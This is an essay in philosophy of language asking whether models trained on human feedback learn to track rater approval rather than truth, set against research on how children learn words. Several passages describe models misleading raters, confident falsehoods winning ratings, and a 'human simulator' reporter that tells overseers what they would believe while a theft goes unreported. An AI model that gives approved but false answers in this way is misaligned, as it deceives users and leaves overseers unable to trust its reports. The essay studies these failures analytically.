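# Children learn words from social feedback too: a reply to the objection that feedback-trained models track approval, not truth

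## The objection about approval and the reply from childhood

Developers tune language models on people's ratings and comparisons of the models' answers, which makes the kinds of answers people liked more probable. Critics raise the approval-versus-truth objection, that this ties a model's words to what people endorse and not to how things are. One tu quoque ("you too") reply is that children also learn words from people who correct and endorse them, yet still manage to talk about dogs, weather and the moon. Philosophers and psychologists were arguing about how much approval can teach about a word long before language models existed.

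Both sides can cite a false statement that somebody approved. In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed 71 people pairs of ChatGPT responses about recent events unknown to the model. In one response, ChatGPT admitted that it might not know the answer. The other gave false information, and participants were told this in the instructions. They preferred the falsehood in 247 of 355 choices. Another 80 people also had to judge whether a sentence in their chosen response was true, and had to wait 30 seconds if they judged wrongly. They chose the falsehood in 273 of 400 cases. These were paid online participants rather than a laboratory's own raters, and the honest alternative was an admission of ignorance, which is less useful to a reader than a full true answer. Still, a developer who trained a model on those choices would have rewarded it for saying false things.

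In a hypothetical case, a two-year-old points at a whale in a picture book and says "fish", and her father says "yes, a fish". He has approved a false statement, just as the participants did. She has made a mistake about whales, and he has failed to catch it. Hardly anyone would conclude that she uses "fish" to mean whatever her father says yes to.

### How approval enters training

The method in dispute is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) divide into three steps in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers usually start with a model that has already learned to continue text from a large body of writing. First, they sample answers from it and collect judgements from raters, often by showing two answers and asking which is better. Second, they fit a reward model, a program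 that gives each answer a number, to match the raters' preferences as closely as possible. Third, they adjust the language model so that its answers get high numbers on average, commonly with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The reward model replaces the rater in this last step, and raters never see most of the answers it scores.

In 2023, Casper and colleagues described RLHF as the central method for finetuning the best language models. By 2026 it had become one of several methods. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) still describe training as often reliant on human labels and feedback. But developers also use verifiable rewards, which can come from an automatic check, such as a program's tests, without a person judging the answer. So the objection applies to part of a current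 model's training.

### The objection in premises

1. RLHF changes a model in whatever direction raises its reward.
2. The reward model copies raters' approval and has no other access to how things are.
3. Where raters approve a falsehood, the reward favours the falsehood.
4. Where raters approve the true answer every time, "say what is true" and "say what raters approve" earn the same reward.
5. So the reward never favours saying what is true over saying what raters approve.

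The objector concludes that RLHF alone cannot connect a model's words to the world and leaves them approval-grounded. A word is approval-grounded for its user when only the approval of others determines what counts as using it correctly.

Much of the literature concentrates on cases where approval does not track truth. Casper and colleagues note that language models tuned by RLHF can sound confident when they are wrong, and that this confidence can win them better ratings. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that its annotators trusted assertive answers more and were less likely to spot factual errors in them. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) borrows Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. He argues that RLHF builds the same indifference into a model, because raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, "none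 of which encode truth". That last claim is too strong. Developers commonly instruct raters to reward truthfulness, as Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, where they defend the view that RLHF connects a model's words to the world. A rater who knows the capital of France and marks down "Lyon" has put a fact about France into the reward. DeVilling does make a good case that the reward signal is impure, and a practical remedy is to use better raters and give them more time and clearer instructions.

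Better raters would not change premise 4, the core of the objection. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) illustrate the problem with a toy example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault with a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show, and another, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has worked out about the room into human terms, while a "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. As long as people judge correctly, the two give the same answers, so they have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces.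 But if a thief hacks the camera, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people mislabel a training scene, training favours the simulator because it copies their mistake.

The reporter in this example learns from people's labels rather than from a reward model, but the same argument applies. Let *T* be the rule of saying what is true and *A* the rule of saying what raters approve of. If *T* and *A* give the same answer to every training prompt, any function that scores answers gives both rules the same total score.

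Even a reward set by an infallible judge of truth could not separate *T* from *A* on prompts where the two agree. Rewarding approval has a different effect only on prompts where they disagree, which would teach *T* under an infallible judge but teach *A* under raters. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) includes a comparison of this kind, in which the experimenters rewarded a model only for correct answers, or only for programs that passed every test, and correctness rose while human approval rose slightly or even fell. So the objection is best put as a claim about the direction of correction. More feedback from raters pushes a model towards what they approve, and towards truth only so far as their approval already tracks it.

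Even so, the objection's last step does not follow from its premises, because the reward could fail to favour *T* without the model learning *A*. Christiano and colleagues do not claim to know which reporter training would find, and they thought it plausible at first sight that the translator would be the more natural one, since the predictor has to understand the room anyway. Something other than the reward might determine which one the model learns, such as what it had learned from text before any rater saw it.

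There is some evidence against the assumption that a learner with two rules open to it will drift towards the true one. Canavan and colleagues tested methods for getting a model to sort true statements from false ones without human labels for the task. On mathematics problems, each with a right and a wrong solution, performance fell when they added to the prompt a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. On political statements that differed both in accuracy and in partisan leaning, most methods picked up the leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy. No technique handled these cases reliably. The evidence is indirect, because the models were fairly small and the methods were not RLHF.

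### The reply and what it needs

The reply from childhood is a parity argument, an argument that like cases should be treated alike. Children learn words through the approval of caregivers, but approval doesn't determine whether what they say is true. A girl who calls a whale a fish is wrong, no matter who agrees with her. Therefore, words learned through approval can still be used to say things that are true or false regardless of approval.

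The reply from childhood works only if children's words do track truth. Without that claim, pointing out that children also learn from approval would extend the objection to children without answering it for models. With that claim, children are a counterexample to the rule that training on approval makes words track approval rather than truth. The counterexample shows that training on approval is not enough to establish that a model's words fail to track truth, but it leaves open whether any particular model's words do.

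The strength of the reply from childhood depends on how much children rely on approval to learn words. If they learn successfully with some help from approval, that refutes the claim that any approval corrupts learning, but it doesn't show that approval is enough on its own. A more careful objector says that approval cannot connect words to the world, so something else must. The reply answers this objection only if approval is the child's main or only source of learning. Otherwise, the objector can credit the child's success to other sources and ask whether the model has them.

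The added premise looks doubtful. Mervis and Mervis's *Role of adult input in young children's category evolution* examines how children stop using a word for too many things. Researchers had proposed three factors: correction, hearing adults use the right word, and being shown what makes a thing a member of the category. A father who shows his daughter the whale's blowhole teaches her something about the whale, and she can learn it whether or not he approves of anything she has said. Models also have sources other than feedback, chiefly the text they learn from before any rater is involved. A fair comparison therefore sets the child's mixture of sources beside the model's. *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, a study from September 2026, makes part of that comparison literal by training reward models on recorded caregiver responses.

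If children and models are alike in the respects that matter, then either both use words that track truth or neither does. The likeness alone doesn't settle which. An optimist can argue that human words plainly track truth, so models' words do too. A sceptic can argue that the objection is sound but also applies to humans, which its proponents didn't intend, and that what people call truth is approval that has become general and stable.

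The sceptical reading weakens the objection itself. The objection needs a contrast between a true answer and an approved one, and people draw that contrast in words they learned as children. If the meaning of those words depends only on approval, "true but not approved" must mean something like "approved by others, or later, but not by these raters". A sceptic can accept this and still complain that a few hundred hurried raters are a poor sample of humanity, but that complaint is about whose approval counts, and no longer about whether answers match the world. The hopeful reading keeps the contrast, but its defenders must explain how a child gets from her father's "yes" to a word that he can misapply.

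Both readings also depend on distinguishing how someone learned a word from what the word means. A pupil may learn "north" entirely for her teacher's praise, but she is still wrong about north when her teacher makes the same mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of enriched uranium, which people can talk about even if they have only ever heard about it. So the objector can't conclude that a model's words are about approval just because it was trained on approval. The history of learning still matters, because when two rules fit everything a learner has done so far, her history is one of the few things that could make it true that she follows one rather than the other. The hopeful side can also go wrong, by relying on what a sentence means to its readers. "Whales are mammals" is about whales for anyone who reads it, whether a biologist or a model wrote it, because of what the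 words mean in the readers' language, but the dispute is about what counts as correct use for the speaker.

### Four questions for comparing learners

The comparison depends on what a learner has besides approval and on what kind of approval it gets. We can determine both by asking four questions, which apply equally to a child and to a model.

1. Does the approver respond to how things are?
2. Does the learner perceive the thing?
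3. Does using the word have results that approval does not decide?
4. Can the learner treat approval as evidence and discount it?

Approval carries information about whales only if the approver's "yes" depends on whether there is a whale. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand trained to grasp an object using feedback from people who saw flat images of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. Parents are generally in the room with the child, so they can see more than those judges could. Roger Brown and Camille Hanlon reported in 1970 that parents' explicit approval did not depend on a child's grammar and seemed to depend on what she meant. Hirsh-Pasek, Treiman and Schneiderman (1984), in *Brown & Hanlon revisited*, found the same in 40 mother–child pairs. But a good view of the scene is not enough to answer the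 objection, because the human simulator, which answers as the judges would, also does perfectly when the judges never err.

Perception gives the learner a second source of evidence, which can conflict with social feedback. The girl with the picture book sees the whale, so if her father called it a teapot, she would have reason to doubt him. A model that receives only text lacks this second source during training, though many current models also take images. But access to the facts does not guarantee their use. The vault's predictor has the information that the camera image is false, and the human simulator does not use it.

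Results matter because they can contradict an approved answer. A child whose father agreed that whales are fish may expect a whale to stay under water, but it will still come up to breathe. A model trained to write programs that must pass tests is in a somewhat similar position. A model trained only with RLHF is not, because the only result it gets for an answer is a score that approximates human approval.

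The girl may also learn that her father is joking, or that he knows little about sea animals, and give his "yes" less weight. To do that, she must already care about something that his approval is evidence about, such as what the animal is. In RLHF, training raises the reward, and the procedure has no step where the model weighs the reward against something else. A model might still learn a lot about where raters go wrong. The human simulator has this knowledge and uses it to give the answer a mistaken person would give.

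## 1957 to 1988: children's words explained by reward and correction

Behaviourist psychologists explained what people and animals do by its circumstances and consequences, without appeal to ideas in the mind. They made the largest claims for the role of approval in learning words. In *Verbal Behavior*, Skinner (1957) applied to speech the terms he had used for laboratory animals. A rat that gets food for pressing a lever while a light is on will press it more often when the light comes on again. Skinner called such a reward a reinforcement, and he held that people teach children to name things in much the same way, with approval in place of food. If he was right, approval is the main source of a child's first words, which is the premise on which the reply from childhood depends.

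### How approval ties a word to a thing

Skinner coined the word "tact" for what people say about the things around them, because it suggests contact with the world. A tact is an utterance that an object or event, or a property of one, evokes or makes more likely. If people regularly reward a girl for saying "doll" when a doll is present, she becomes more likely to say it when she sees one. Skinner contrasted the tact with the mand, an utterance such as a thirsty child's "water!", which depends on what the speaker lacks. A listener can infer something about the surroundings from a tact regardless of the speaker's state, whereas a mand lets the listener infer something about the speaker regardless of the surroundings.

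In his example of this teaching, an adult and a child have a red object in front of them. The adult asks what colour it is, and the child says "red". The adult sees that the word matches the object and says "Right!". After enough of these exchanges, red things make the child likely to say "red".

Approval suits this work better than food because it is a generalised reinforcement, a reward that is worth having whatever the learner needs. If a girl got milk every time she said "doll", she would soon say it when she was thirsty, even with no doll there. But she wants approval at nearly all times, so the presence of a doll, rather than thirst, predicts when the word will be rewarded. On Skinner's account, approval therefore makes her use of the word depend on the presence of the thing it names.

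The account also has to explain why adults approve only when the word fits. Skinner argued that communities teach tacts because listeners can use them to act on things they have not seen or heard for themselves. For example, someone answers the telephone and calls out "Telephone for you". The listener, who could not have known this otherwise, takes the call and says "Thanks!". If the call is for somebody else, the listener soon responds less pleasantly.

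Skinner refused to say that a tact refers to its object or describes it. He thought it more useful to say that the object makes the utterance more probable. This is a problem for anyone who uses his theory to support the reply that children learn words from social feedback too, because a probability can't be mistaken. If whales and trout both make a girl likely to say "fish", that is simply how she responds. But Skinner also observed that people call an utterance "true" or "correct" when it matches the situation closely and a listener can rely on it to infer what the situation is. People can approve of an utterance that doesn't meet this condition. If the girl calls a whale a fish and everyone within earshot says "Right!", a listener who then expects the whale to have gills will still be wrong.

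### Approval that distorts

Skinner described how approval can make speech less accurate. He thought that speakers had probably never achieved a "pure" tact, whose form would depend only on the thing it described. Scientists come closest, in his view, because their communities suppress the speaker's special interests. Speech becomes distorted when listeners give more approval to some contents than to others. For example, a fisherman overestimates the size of his catch, and a child whose remark delighted the family repeats it on an occasion that it doesn't fit. In the extreme case, which people call a lie, a speaker says something incompatible with what the circumstances would normally lead them to say.

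Skinner's fullest example is the troubadour, who starts by recounting heroic deeds that really happened. In later tellings he keeps the parts his listeners approved of because they were interesting or flattering. Then he enlarges the battle and makes the fighters braver. In the end he describes scenes he never saw, and only approval governs what he says. Skinner thought forced confessions go wrong for a similar reason. The threat ends when the prisoner says the required thing, true or not, so prisoners exaggerate or invent. Even very slight approval can have an effect. Skinner cites an experiment Greenspoon published in 1955, in which the experimenter smiled or nodded whenever a person said a plural noun, and plural nouns became more frequent.

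So Skinner's theory, which derives naming from approval, also contains a precedent for the objection that feedback-trained models track approval, not truth. The theory and the objection are compatible because Skinner distinguished approval for any utterance that matches its object from extra approval for particular contents. The troubadour's audience rewards him for describing a bigger battle whether or not one took place, much as a rater may reward a confident tone whether or not the answer is right.

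Skinner also thought that listeners who act on a stretched report, and are worse off for it, then withhold approval or punish the speaker. They tolerate fiction because they don't act on it. By that reasoning, approval should stay closest to the facts where the approver has to rely on what the speaker says. But parents hardly rely on a two-year-old to tell them that there is a doll on the floor. Skinner explained their approval by other rewards, such as the praise that parents receive for a talented child, and a parent who enjoys that praise might well approve too readily. His example of an adult who says "Right!" only to the right word describes good teaching, and observation is needed to find out whether parents behave like that.

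### Quine's many observers

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher Quine adopted Skinner's account of first words and used it to ask how people who see things differently come to use a word the same way. He imagined a baby who babbles something like "Mama" just as the mother's face comes near. The pleased mother rewards the sound. A breeze was also blowing, so the baby may say "Mama" to the next breeze too, but nobody rewards that and the habit dies out. In Quine's summary, early word learning depends on society rewarding a response to stimulations that "merit the response, from society's point of view", and discouraging it otherwise.

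Adults can't always observe what makes a child's word appropriate. They don't feel the child's pain, so they teach "ouch" by looking for a wince or a blow. When a child says "red", an adult can look at the same object and approve if it looks red, so the object prompts both the word and the approval.

Quine's most instructive example is the word "square." When several people look at a tile from different places, each eye receives a differently skewed image. A learner who followed the simplest rule, saying "square" whenever the image in her own eye is square, would go wrong because the people around her apply the word to the tile and see it from other angles. She does well with all of them only if she calls square things square. Quine called this effect the objective pull, and argued that because words are social tools, objectivity helps them survive.

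The objective pull supports the reply from childhood better than anything in Skinner, because it explains why a child who learns from approvers would learn about something other than the approvers. It works because the approvers see the object from different positions. A thousand more judges at the same screen would have missed the failure of Casper and colleagues' robotic hand, which someone standing to one side would have seen.

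But different viewpoints cancel out only the errors that differ between them. A crowd on a quay can look at a whale from every side and agree that it is a fish. The objective pull would not then lead a child to another word, and Quine's phrase "from society's point of view" lets the crowd decide which word is right. He did think speakers can rely on more than the approval of single remarks. A chemist who sees a green tint in a test tube says there was copper in it, because he has learned a theory that links the colour with copper. A crowd that believes fish have gills could likewise find out in time that it was wrong about whales. A baby who has just learned "Mama" has no such theory.

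Another of Quine's cases supports the objection. A man who is colour-blind between red and green has had the same training with "red" as everyone else and uses the word about as well. He relies on other signs, such as shape and setting, to include fires and sunsets, exclude grass, and count lobsters as red only after boiling. Quine compared speakers to bushes trimmed into identical elephants, with different twigs and branches inside. Approval shaped how the man used the word but did not determine which rule he followed. Like the two rules in the objection's fourth premise, his rule and the usual one earn the same approval in ordinary cases, though his might lead him to misjudge a red leaf.

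Quine thought it made no sense to look for a difference in meaning between two speakers who would respond alike in every case. His view doesn't help here, because the colour-blind man and his neighbours would respond differently in some cases, as would the two reporters in the vault example.

Quine also credited the child with abilities that approval does not supply. She must already sense that some things are more alike than others. Otherwise, a dozen rewards for saying "red" of red things would prepare her no better for another red thing than for a blue one. He also held that once she can repeat new words, she picks up language quickly with little or no deliberate encouragement. And he was willing to count it as a reward when other people used a word as she did. If so, "reward" includes hearing people talk, and a child who needs so little encouragement is no longer a clear case of a learner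 who depends on approval.

### What parents approve of

In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), Noam Chomsky had already attacked the claim that children need such rewards. Skinner had written that adults first reward anything that vaguely resembles the right form and later insist on something closer. Chomsky answered that he could find "no support whatsoever" for the doctrine that slow and careful shaping is absolutely necessary (quoted in Morgan, Bonamo and Travis, *Negative Evidence on Negative Evidence*, 1995). He added that if the theory really required such shaping, that was a reason to reject the theory.

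Quine, who cites Chomsky among Skinner's critics, made the weaker claim that Skinner's description was true of a good part of how children first learn words. If so, approval is only one of several sources of word learning, which is not enough to answer the more careful objector.

Brown and Hanlon's 1970 study examined this question using recorded conversations. *How Research Methodologies Influence Findings* (Seedhouse, 2010) describes how they listed the exchanges in which a parent responded to a child with approval, such as "That's right" or "Very good", or disapproval, such as "That's wrong" or "No". They then compared the grammar of the approved and disapproved sentences. Parents' approval matched the truth of what they understood the child to mean, even from an incomplete sentence, rather than the grammar. For example, a boy called Adam said in a perfectly grammatical sentence that Walt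 Disney was on television on Tuesday, and his mother told him no because he had the day wrong.

Seedhouse objects that a parent can correct a child without any such marker. At three years and four months, Adam asks "did he took his pencil sharpener?", his mother repeats the question with "take", and a few turns later he says "did he take it?". Examples like this count against later researchers' conclusion that parents never correct grammar, but not against the finding about truth. Seedhouse's explanation for that finding is that an adult in conversation has to respond to what the child means, and corrects any errors of form in passing.

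A 1984 replication by Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues, with equal numbers of children aged two, three, four and five, added a qualification. Mothers of two-year-olds were more likely to repeat a child's ungrammatical sentences than her grammatical ones. A child could in principle learn something about grammar from which sentences her mother repeated, but whether children do so remained an open question.

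In *Feedback to first language learners*, Demetras, Post and Snow (1986) looked more closely at four college-educated mothers talking at home with their two-year-olds. Explicit approval and correction concerned the meaning or truth of what the child had said, except when one mother approved of her child's saying "please". When a boy called Alex said "orange juice", his mother answered "No" and told him that this one wasn't orange.

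This evidence supports the reply from childhood. When Adam's mother says no, she is responding to the television schedule, so her approval carries information about something outside the conversation. A child who adjusts what he says to suit her will usually end up saying what is true. If parents had approved whatever sounded sweet or well formed, a child would have been learning to please them whether or not what he said was true.

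The mother's correction is informative only as far as she knows the schedule. The researchers related approval to the truth of the child's statement as the parent saw it, and a mother who was mistaken about the schedule would have said no just as confidently. Adam could hardly have noticed her mistake, because he could learn about the schedule only from people, whereas Alex could at least look at the juice. Parents are usually right about juice and dolls, so ordinary family conversation can hardly show whether they approve what is true or what they believe.

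Explicit approval and correction are also scarce. On average, the four mothers explicitly approved in about 15 per cent of their immediate replies and explicitly corrected in about 3 per cent. One of them never corrected her son in an immediate reply. Communicative feedback, which shows a child whether she was understood, was much more common. The mothers asked for clarification in 26 per cent of immediate replies and carried on with the conversation in half. Demetras and colleagues suggest that a child may take carrying on as approval. If so, it is approval for being intelligible, and a false statement can be intelligible too. Requests for clarification are no more specific. When a boy called Ben said "hat" and his mother asked whether "she" had a hat on, his mother might have missed the word, its role in the sentence or his purpose in saying it. Six judges who read such exchanges could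 agree reliably on what had gone wrong only when the child had mispronounced something.

Rejecting a statement also doesn't establish that a word was misused. Alex may have known what "orange" means and misjudged the drink, or he may have seen the drink clearly and used "orange" for any juice. His mother's "No" fits both mistakes, but he would have to correct something different in each case. Morgan and colleagues, writing about grammar, say that to learn from a correction a child must notice that the reply differs from ordinary talk, take it as a sign of error, and change the rule that produced the error. Their study of article use by Adam and two other children, with more than 9,000 nouns, did not find that parents' reformulations worked as corrections.

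### Words that children use too widely

The mistake is easier to identify when the child misnames an object in front of her. In a common version, which developmental psychologists call overextension, the child uses a word for too many things, such as "dog" for a cow. Skinner's theory suggests that adults can correct this by rewarding "dog" for dogs and withholding the reward for cows, which sharpens the control that dogs have over the word. Three studies from the 1980s let us compare this remedy with others.

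In *Inappropriate Word Usage in Young Children*, Chapman followed four children for ten months, starting when they were between nine and ten months old. She visited them at home, monthly at first and later twice a week, and tested how they understood and used five words: "ball", "car", "dog", "hat" and "kitty". When a child wrongly used one of these words for something similar, the experimenter accepted the word, corrected it and gave the right name, or corrected it and added an explanation. Correction with an explanation appeared to help the children most in learning the right name, followed by correction with the right name and then acceptance.

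In Chapman's experiment, children learned least when the adult accepted the wrong word, as the father does when he agrees that a whale is a fish. This gives only limited support to the view that mistaken approval does harm, because an adult who accepts "dog" for a cow also hasn't said "cow", and a child is unlikely to learn a name that nobody has told her. We can't tell how much of the difference came from the approval and how much from the missing word. The comparison between the two kinds of correction is more informative. The adult rejected the child's word in both, so the advantage of an explanation must come from something other than disapproval. With four children, though, a single quick learner or an easy word could have skewed the result, and Chapman reports the order of the three responses cautiously.

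Mervis and Mervis reached a similar conclusion in 1988 by observing what adults said and did unprompted. They followed toddlers over time and tested which things the children thought each word covered. Of the three influences they compared, showing toddlers the features that make an object what it is helped them most to adopt the adult category. Correction and hearing the right word helped less, and purely linguistic input played only a minor role at first. However, the adults chose when to demonstrate these features and may have done so when a child already seemed ready to learn, which would make demonstrations look more effective than they are.

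A companion experiment by Banigan and Mervis (1988) removes this worry because the experimenters decided how each child was taught. They taught 56 two-year-olds new names for objects that the children had been calling by another word. For example, if a child called a round money box a ball, an adult might just tell her that it was a bank, or might also describe the slot for coins, push a coin through it, or do both. Naming the object while both describing and demonstrating its important features worked best, followed by naming it with a demonstration alone. At this age, giving the name was not effective by itself or with only a verbal description.

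This is the strongest evidence in the group, with fourteen times as many children as Chapman had, and it counts against Skinner's remedy as a full account. In all four conditions an adult told the child what the object was called. If hearing the right name were what corrected the child, the name alone should have helped somewhat, but it made a difference only when the adult also did something with the object. Another result may help to explain why: children of this age did not yet assume that a thing has only one everyday name, so being told "bank" gave them no reason to stop saying "ball".

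Chapman's result with explanations seems inconsistent with Banigan and Mervis's, because their children were older than hers and verbal description helped them so little. A likely reason is that an adult explaining to a toddler what a hat is for also demonstrates it by putting the hat on someone's head. Chapman's experimenter also came back week after week. Either the demonstration or the repeated visits would make an explanation help more than a single spoken description.

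Quine's account of what a child brings to word learning suggests how a demonstration works. He pointed out that a red ball is like a green ball when a child is learning "ball", but more like a red kerchief when she is learning "red". Likeness depends on which feature one compares, and neither a name nor a "no" indicates which feature that is. The girl with the money box has correctly grouped it with balls by shape. When the coin goes through the slot, she can see for herself another feature to compare.

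When the object is in view, correction helps mainly by making the child look at it again. She can learn from "no" that the word was wrong, and the demonstration gives her a feature to look for next time, when the adult may be absent or may agree with the wrong name. People still decide which features count. Nothing about whales makes breathing air matter more than having fins when deciding whether to call them fish, so the child has to learn that from people who already speak the language. Once she has learned it, their approval does not affect whether the animal in front of her breathes air.

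## 1969 to 2003: truth as a norm that arises in social practice

Other people taught the girl with the picture book about fish, partly by accepting some of her remarks and rejecting others. She can use what they taught her to show that one of them accepted a false remark, and the reply from childhood has to explain how this is possible. Several philosophers looked for the explanation in how people treat each other's assertions. On their view, people who approve, reject and argue can come to hold one another to a truth norm, the standard by which an assertion is wrong if things are not as the speaker says, however sincere, justified or popular the assertion is.

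### Trainers and trainees

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars agreed with Skinner that reinforcement shapes a child's first words, but he wanted to keep the idea that some uses of a word are correct and others are mistakes. He began with a puzzle about rules in *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954, expanded in 1963), which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* counts among the essays that laid the groundwork for his system. Obeying a rule, as opposed to merely acting in line with it, requires understanding it. If a child learned a language by learning to obey its rules, he would therefore need another language to understand them in, and he would have to learn the rules of that language first.

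In *Language as Thought and as Communication* (1969), Sellars avoided the puzzle by separating two kinds of rule. An ought-to-do is a rule about how to act, so it applies only to those who can understand it. An ought-to-be is a rule about how something should be, whether or not that thing understands anything. For instance, clock chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour. Clocks don't follow this rule themselves, but the people who look after them have to make sure the chimes strike when they should.

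Like the clock, a child who is starting to speak depends on others to make its behaviour what it ought to be. In *Meaning as Functional Classification*, Sellars (1974) imagined adults reasoning that children ought to show a certain pattern of behaviour, and that adults ought to do whatever is likely to bring it about. The adults reward behaviour that fits the pattern and let other behaviour fade. Sellars wrote, "Trainees conform to ought-to-be's because trainers obey corresponding ought-to-do's."

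The pattern has three parts. The child learns to respond to things with suitable words, such as "This is red" in front of something red. He learns to move from some sentences to others, as in "Lightning, so shortly thunder", and to avoid combinations such as "It is raining and it is not raining". He also learns to act on what he says, so that he raises his hand after saying "I will now raise my hand". Skinner's tact covers only the first part. Sellars thought the combinations a speaker avoids matter far more than those he produces.

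Approval plays a smaller role here than the objection claims. It is only the trainer's means of getting a child to conform to a rule, and the rule is about red things. A mother who smiles when her son calls an orange cup red has therefore broken a rule that she herself accepts. The father who agrees that a whale is a fish has also failed to do what he ought to do as a trainer, even if neither he nor his daughter ever notices.

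Sellars also described two ways of arriving at a sentence. Jones thinks "All men are mortal", and then "So, no non-mortals are men". Smith reasons that he is entitled to the first sentence and that this entitles him to the second, and then states the second. Both arrive at the second sentence, but Sellars says that only Jones has inferred it from the first, while Smith has worked out what he may say. A learner who asks of every sentence whether it would meet with approval is like Smith, and Sellars did not think ordinary speakers learn to reason this way. On his account, training gives them habits of perceiving and inferring, which never turn into acts of obeying a rule.

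Later the child becomes what Sellars calls a full-fledged member of the community, who can think about words as well as things, criticise what others say and what he himself says, and even devise new standards and change the language to suit them. Sellars thought a learner gropes in all these directions at once, and he warned against picturing them as a layer cake, with talk about things at the bottom and talk about words on top.

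This explains how one child can be wrong and one parent can approve the wrong word. But Sellars's trainers already know the rules. They were once trainees themselves, and their own trainers corrected them in a limited number of cases.

### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke showed how little a limited number of cases settles. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), he set out an argument that had struck him while reading Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had compared following a rule to obeying an order, something people do because of their training. Suppose a man has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" he has always meant a different function, which Kripke called quus:

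*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if both *x* and *y* are less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

If the sceptic is right, the man should have answered 5 to stay true to what he meant. His past sums can't rule this out, because they all fit both functions. He may remember learning that to add is to put two heaps together and count them, but the sceptic will say that what he meant by "count" also differs from ordinary counting when one of the heaps has 57 or more items. His inclination to say 125 determines what he will answer, but it doesn't show that he ought to answer that way, because people can also be inclined to make mistakes. Some reliably forget to carry, for example.

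Kripke's sceptic goes further than the objection's fourth premise, in which two rules earned the same reward. The sceptic claims that there is no inner fact about which rule anyone has learned. If the sceptic is right, a defender of the reply can't appeal to such a fact to distinguish a child from a model.

Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts this about a person considered alone, and asks instead when people are willing to say that somebody means addition. A teacher says that a pupil means addition when his answers agree with hers often enough and his mistakes are not bizarre. If he begins to answer 5, she takes it back. The pupil now has a standard he can fail to meet, because other people may answer differently. Someone with no community to check him would have only his own sense of being right.

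Critics replied that this moves the difficulty from one person to many. If everybody answered 5, nobody would be left to object. Crispin Wright, who had defended a community view in *Wittgenstein on the Foundations of Mathematics* (1980), accepted that there is no authority above the community and so no standard for it to meet. Paul Boghossian pressed the objection with an example in *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989). A cow on a dark night may look so much like a horse that anyone would call it a horse. If "horse" applies to whatever people generally call a horse, then this cow is a horse and calling it one is not a mistake.

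Kripke anticipated part of this. He denied that 125 is made the right answer by the fact that nearly everyone would give it, since that would only repeat the appeal to inclinations on a larger scale. His account covers when people accept or reject each other as adders, and leaves the value of 68 + 57 to arithmetic. He therefore doesn't have to say that the community is always right, but he also doesn't explain how the whole community could be wrong. The reply from childhood requires that explanation if a child is to learn from a family that shares her father's mistake.

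### Novices and masters

Meredith Williams, who defended a social reading of Wittgenstein in *Wittgenstein, Mind and Meaning* (1999), gave agreement a different role. In her account, a novice learns from masters, people already competent in a practice. When the novice says "red" in front of a red cup, her remark alone hardly amounts to a judgement, because she can't yet explain, defend or withdraw it. The masters supply what she lacks and correct her as if she had made a claim, and she gradually learns to make claims by being treated this way. She also learns what counts as doing the same thing again, which she couldn't have learned just by looking at the cup.

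The masters need to agree with one another for this to work, but their agreement doesn't make a judgement correct. Wittgenstein compares this with measuring. If people who measured the same table kept getting wildly different results, there would be no such thing as measuring length. But agreement doesn't make the table a metre long, and someone who misreads the ruler is wrong even if others agree with him.

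Williams's view therefore allows that everyone could be wrong about whales. The masters could all be wrong to call whales fish, because what they agree on about lungs, gills and water counts against it. They could hardly be wrong about nearly everything, since too little agreement would then remain to give their words a use. This limit is reasonable, but her account requires the masters to be able to use some of their agreements to correct others, and she says more about how novices come to depend on the masters than about how anyone comes to correct them.

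### What he takes to be so, and what is so

Robert Brandom, an American philosopher who built on Sellars's work, tried to derive that ability from the way people keep track of a conversation. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he compares speakers to scorekeepers. Someone who asserts a sentence commits himself to it and to whatever follows from it. He is entitled to that commitment if he can give a reason for it or point to someone who can. Each listener keeps track of every speaker's commitments and entitlements, and can compare them with her own commitments.

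So every scorekeeper needs two columns, one for what the other person believes and one for what the scorekeeper believes. Suppose the father's sister knows that whales breathe air. She can report that he believes that whales are fish, or that he believes, of certain animals that breathe air, that they are fish. The first report puts his belief in terms he would accept. The second uses her own view of the animals to say what his belief is about, so anyone who shares that view can tell from it that he is mistaken. He can keep score on her in the same way, so both can distinguish what someone takes to be so from what is so without either being an authority.

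Brandom used this to reject accounts that give the community final authority over what is correct, because they treat one point of view, "ours", as immune to error. If all scorekeeping is done by individuals on individuals, no point of view has that privilege. Everyone distinguishes what is correct from what people merely take to be correct, but they draw the line in different places.

In *Articulating Reasons* (2000), Brandom added a test for whether a practice can separate truth from approval. Whenever a woman is in a position to say "The cloth is red", she is also in a position to say "I am entitled to claim that the cloth is red", and vice versa. A theory that sorts sentences only into those she may assert and those she may not would therefore make the two equivalent. Brandom distinguishes them by what each rules out. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one removes entitlement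 to the other. "No creature able to make claims has ever existed" is incompatible with her being entitled to claim anything, but not with the cloth being red. The two sentences therefore differ in content, even though she is never in a position to assert only one of them.

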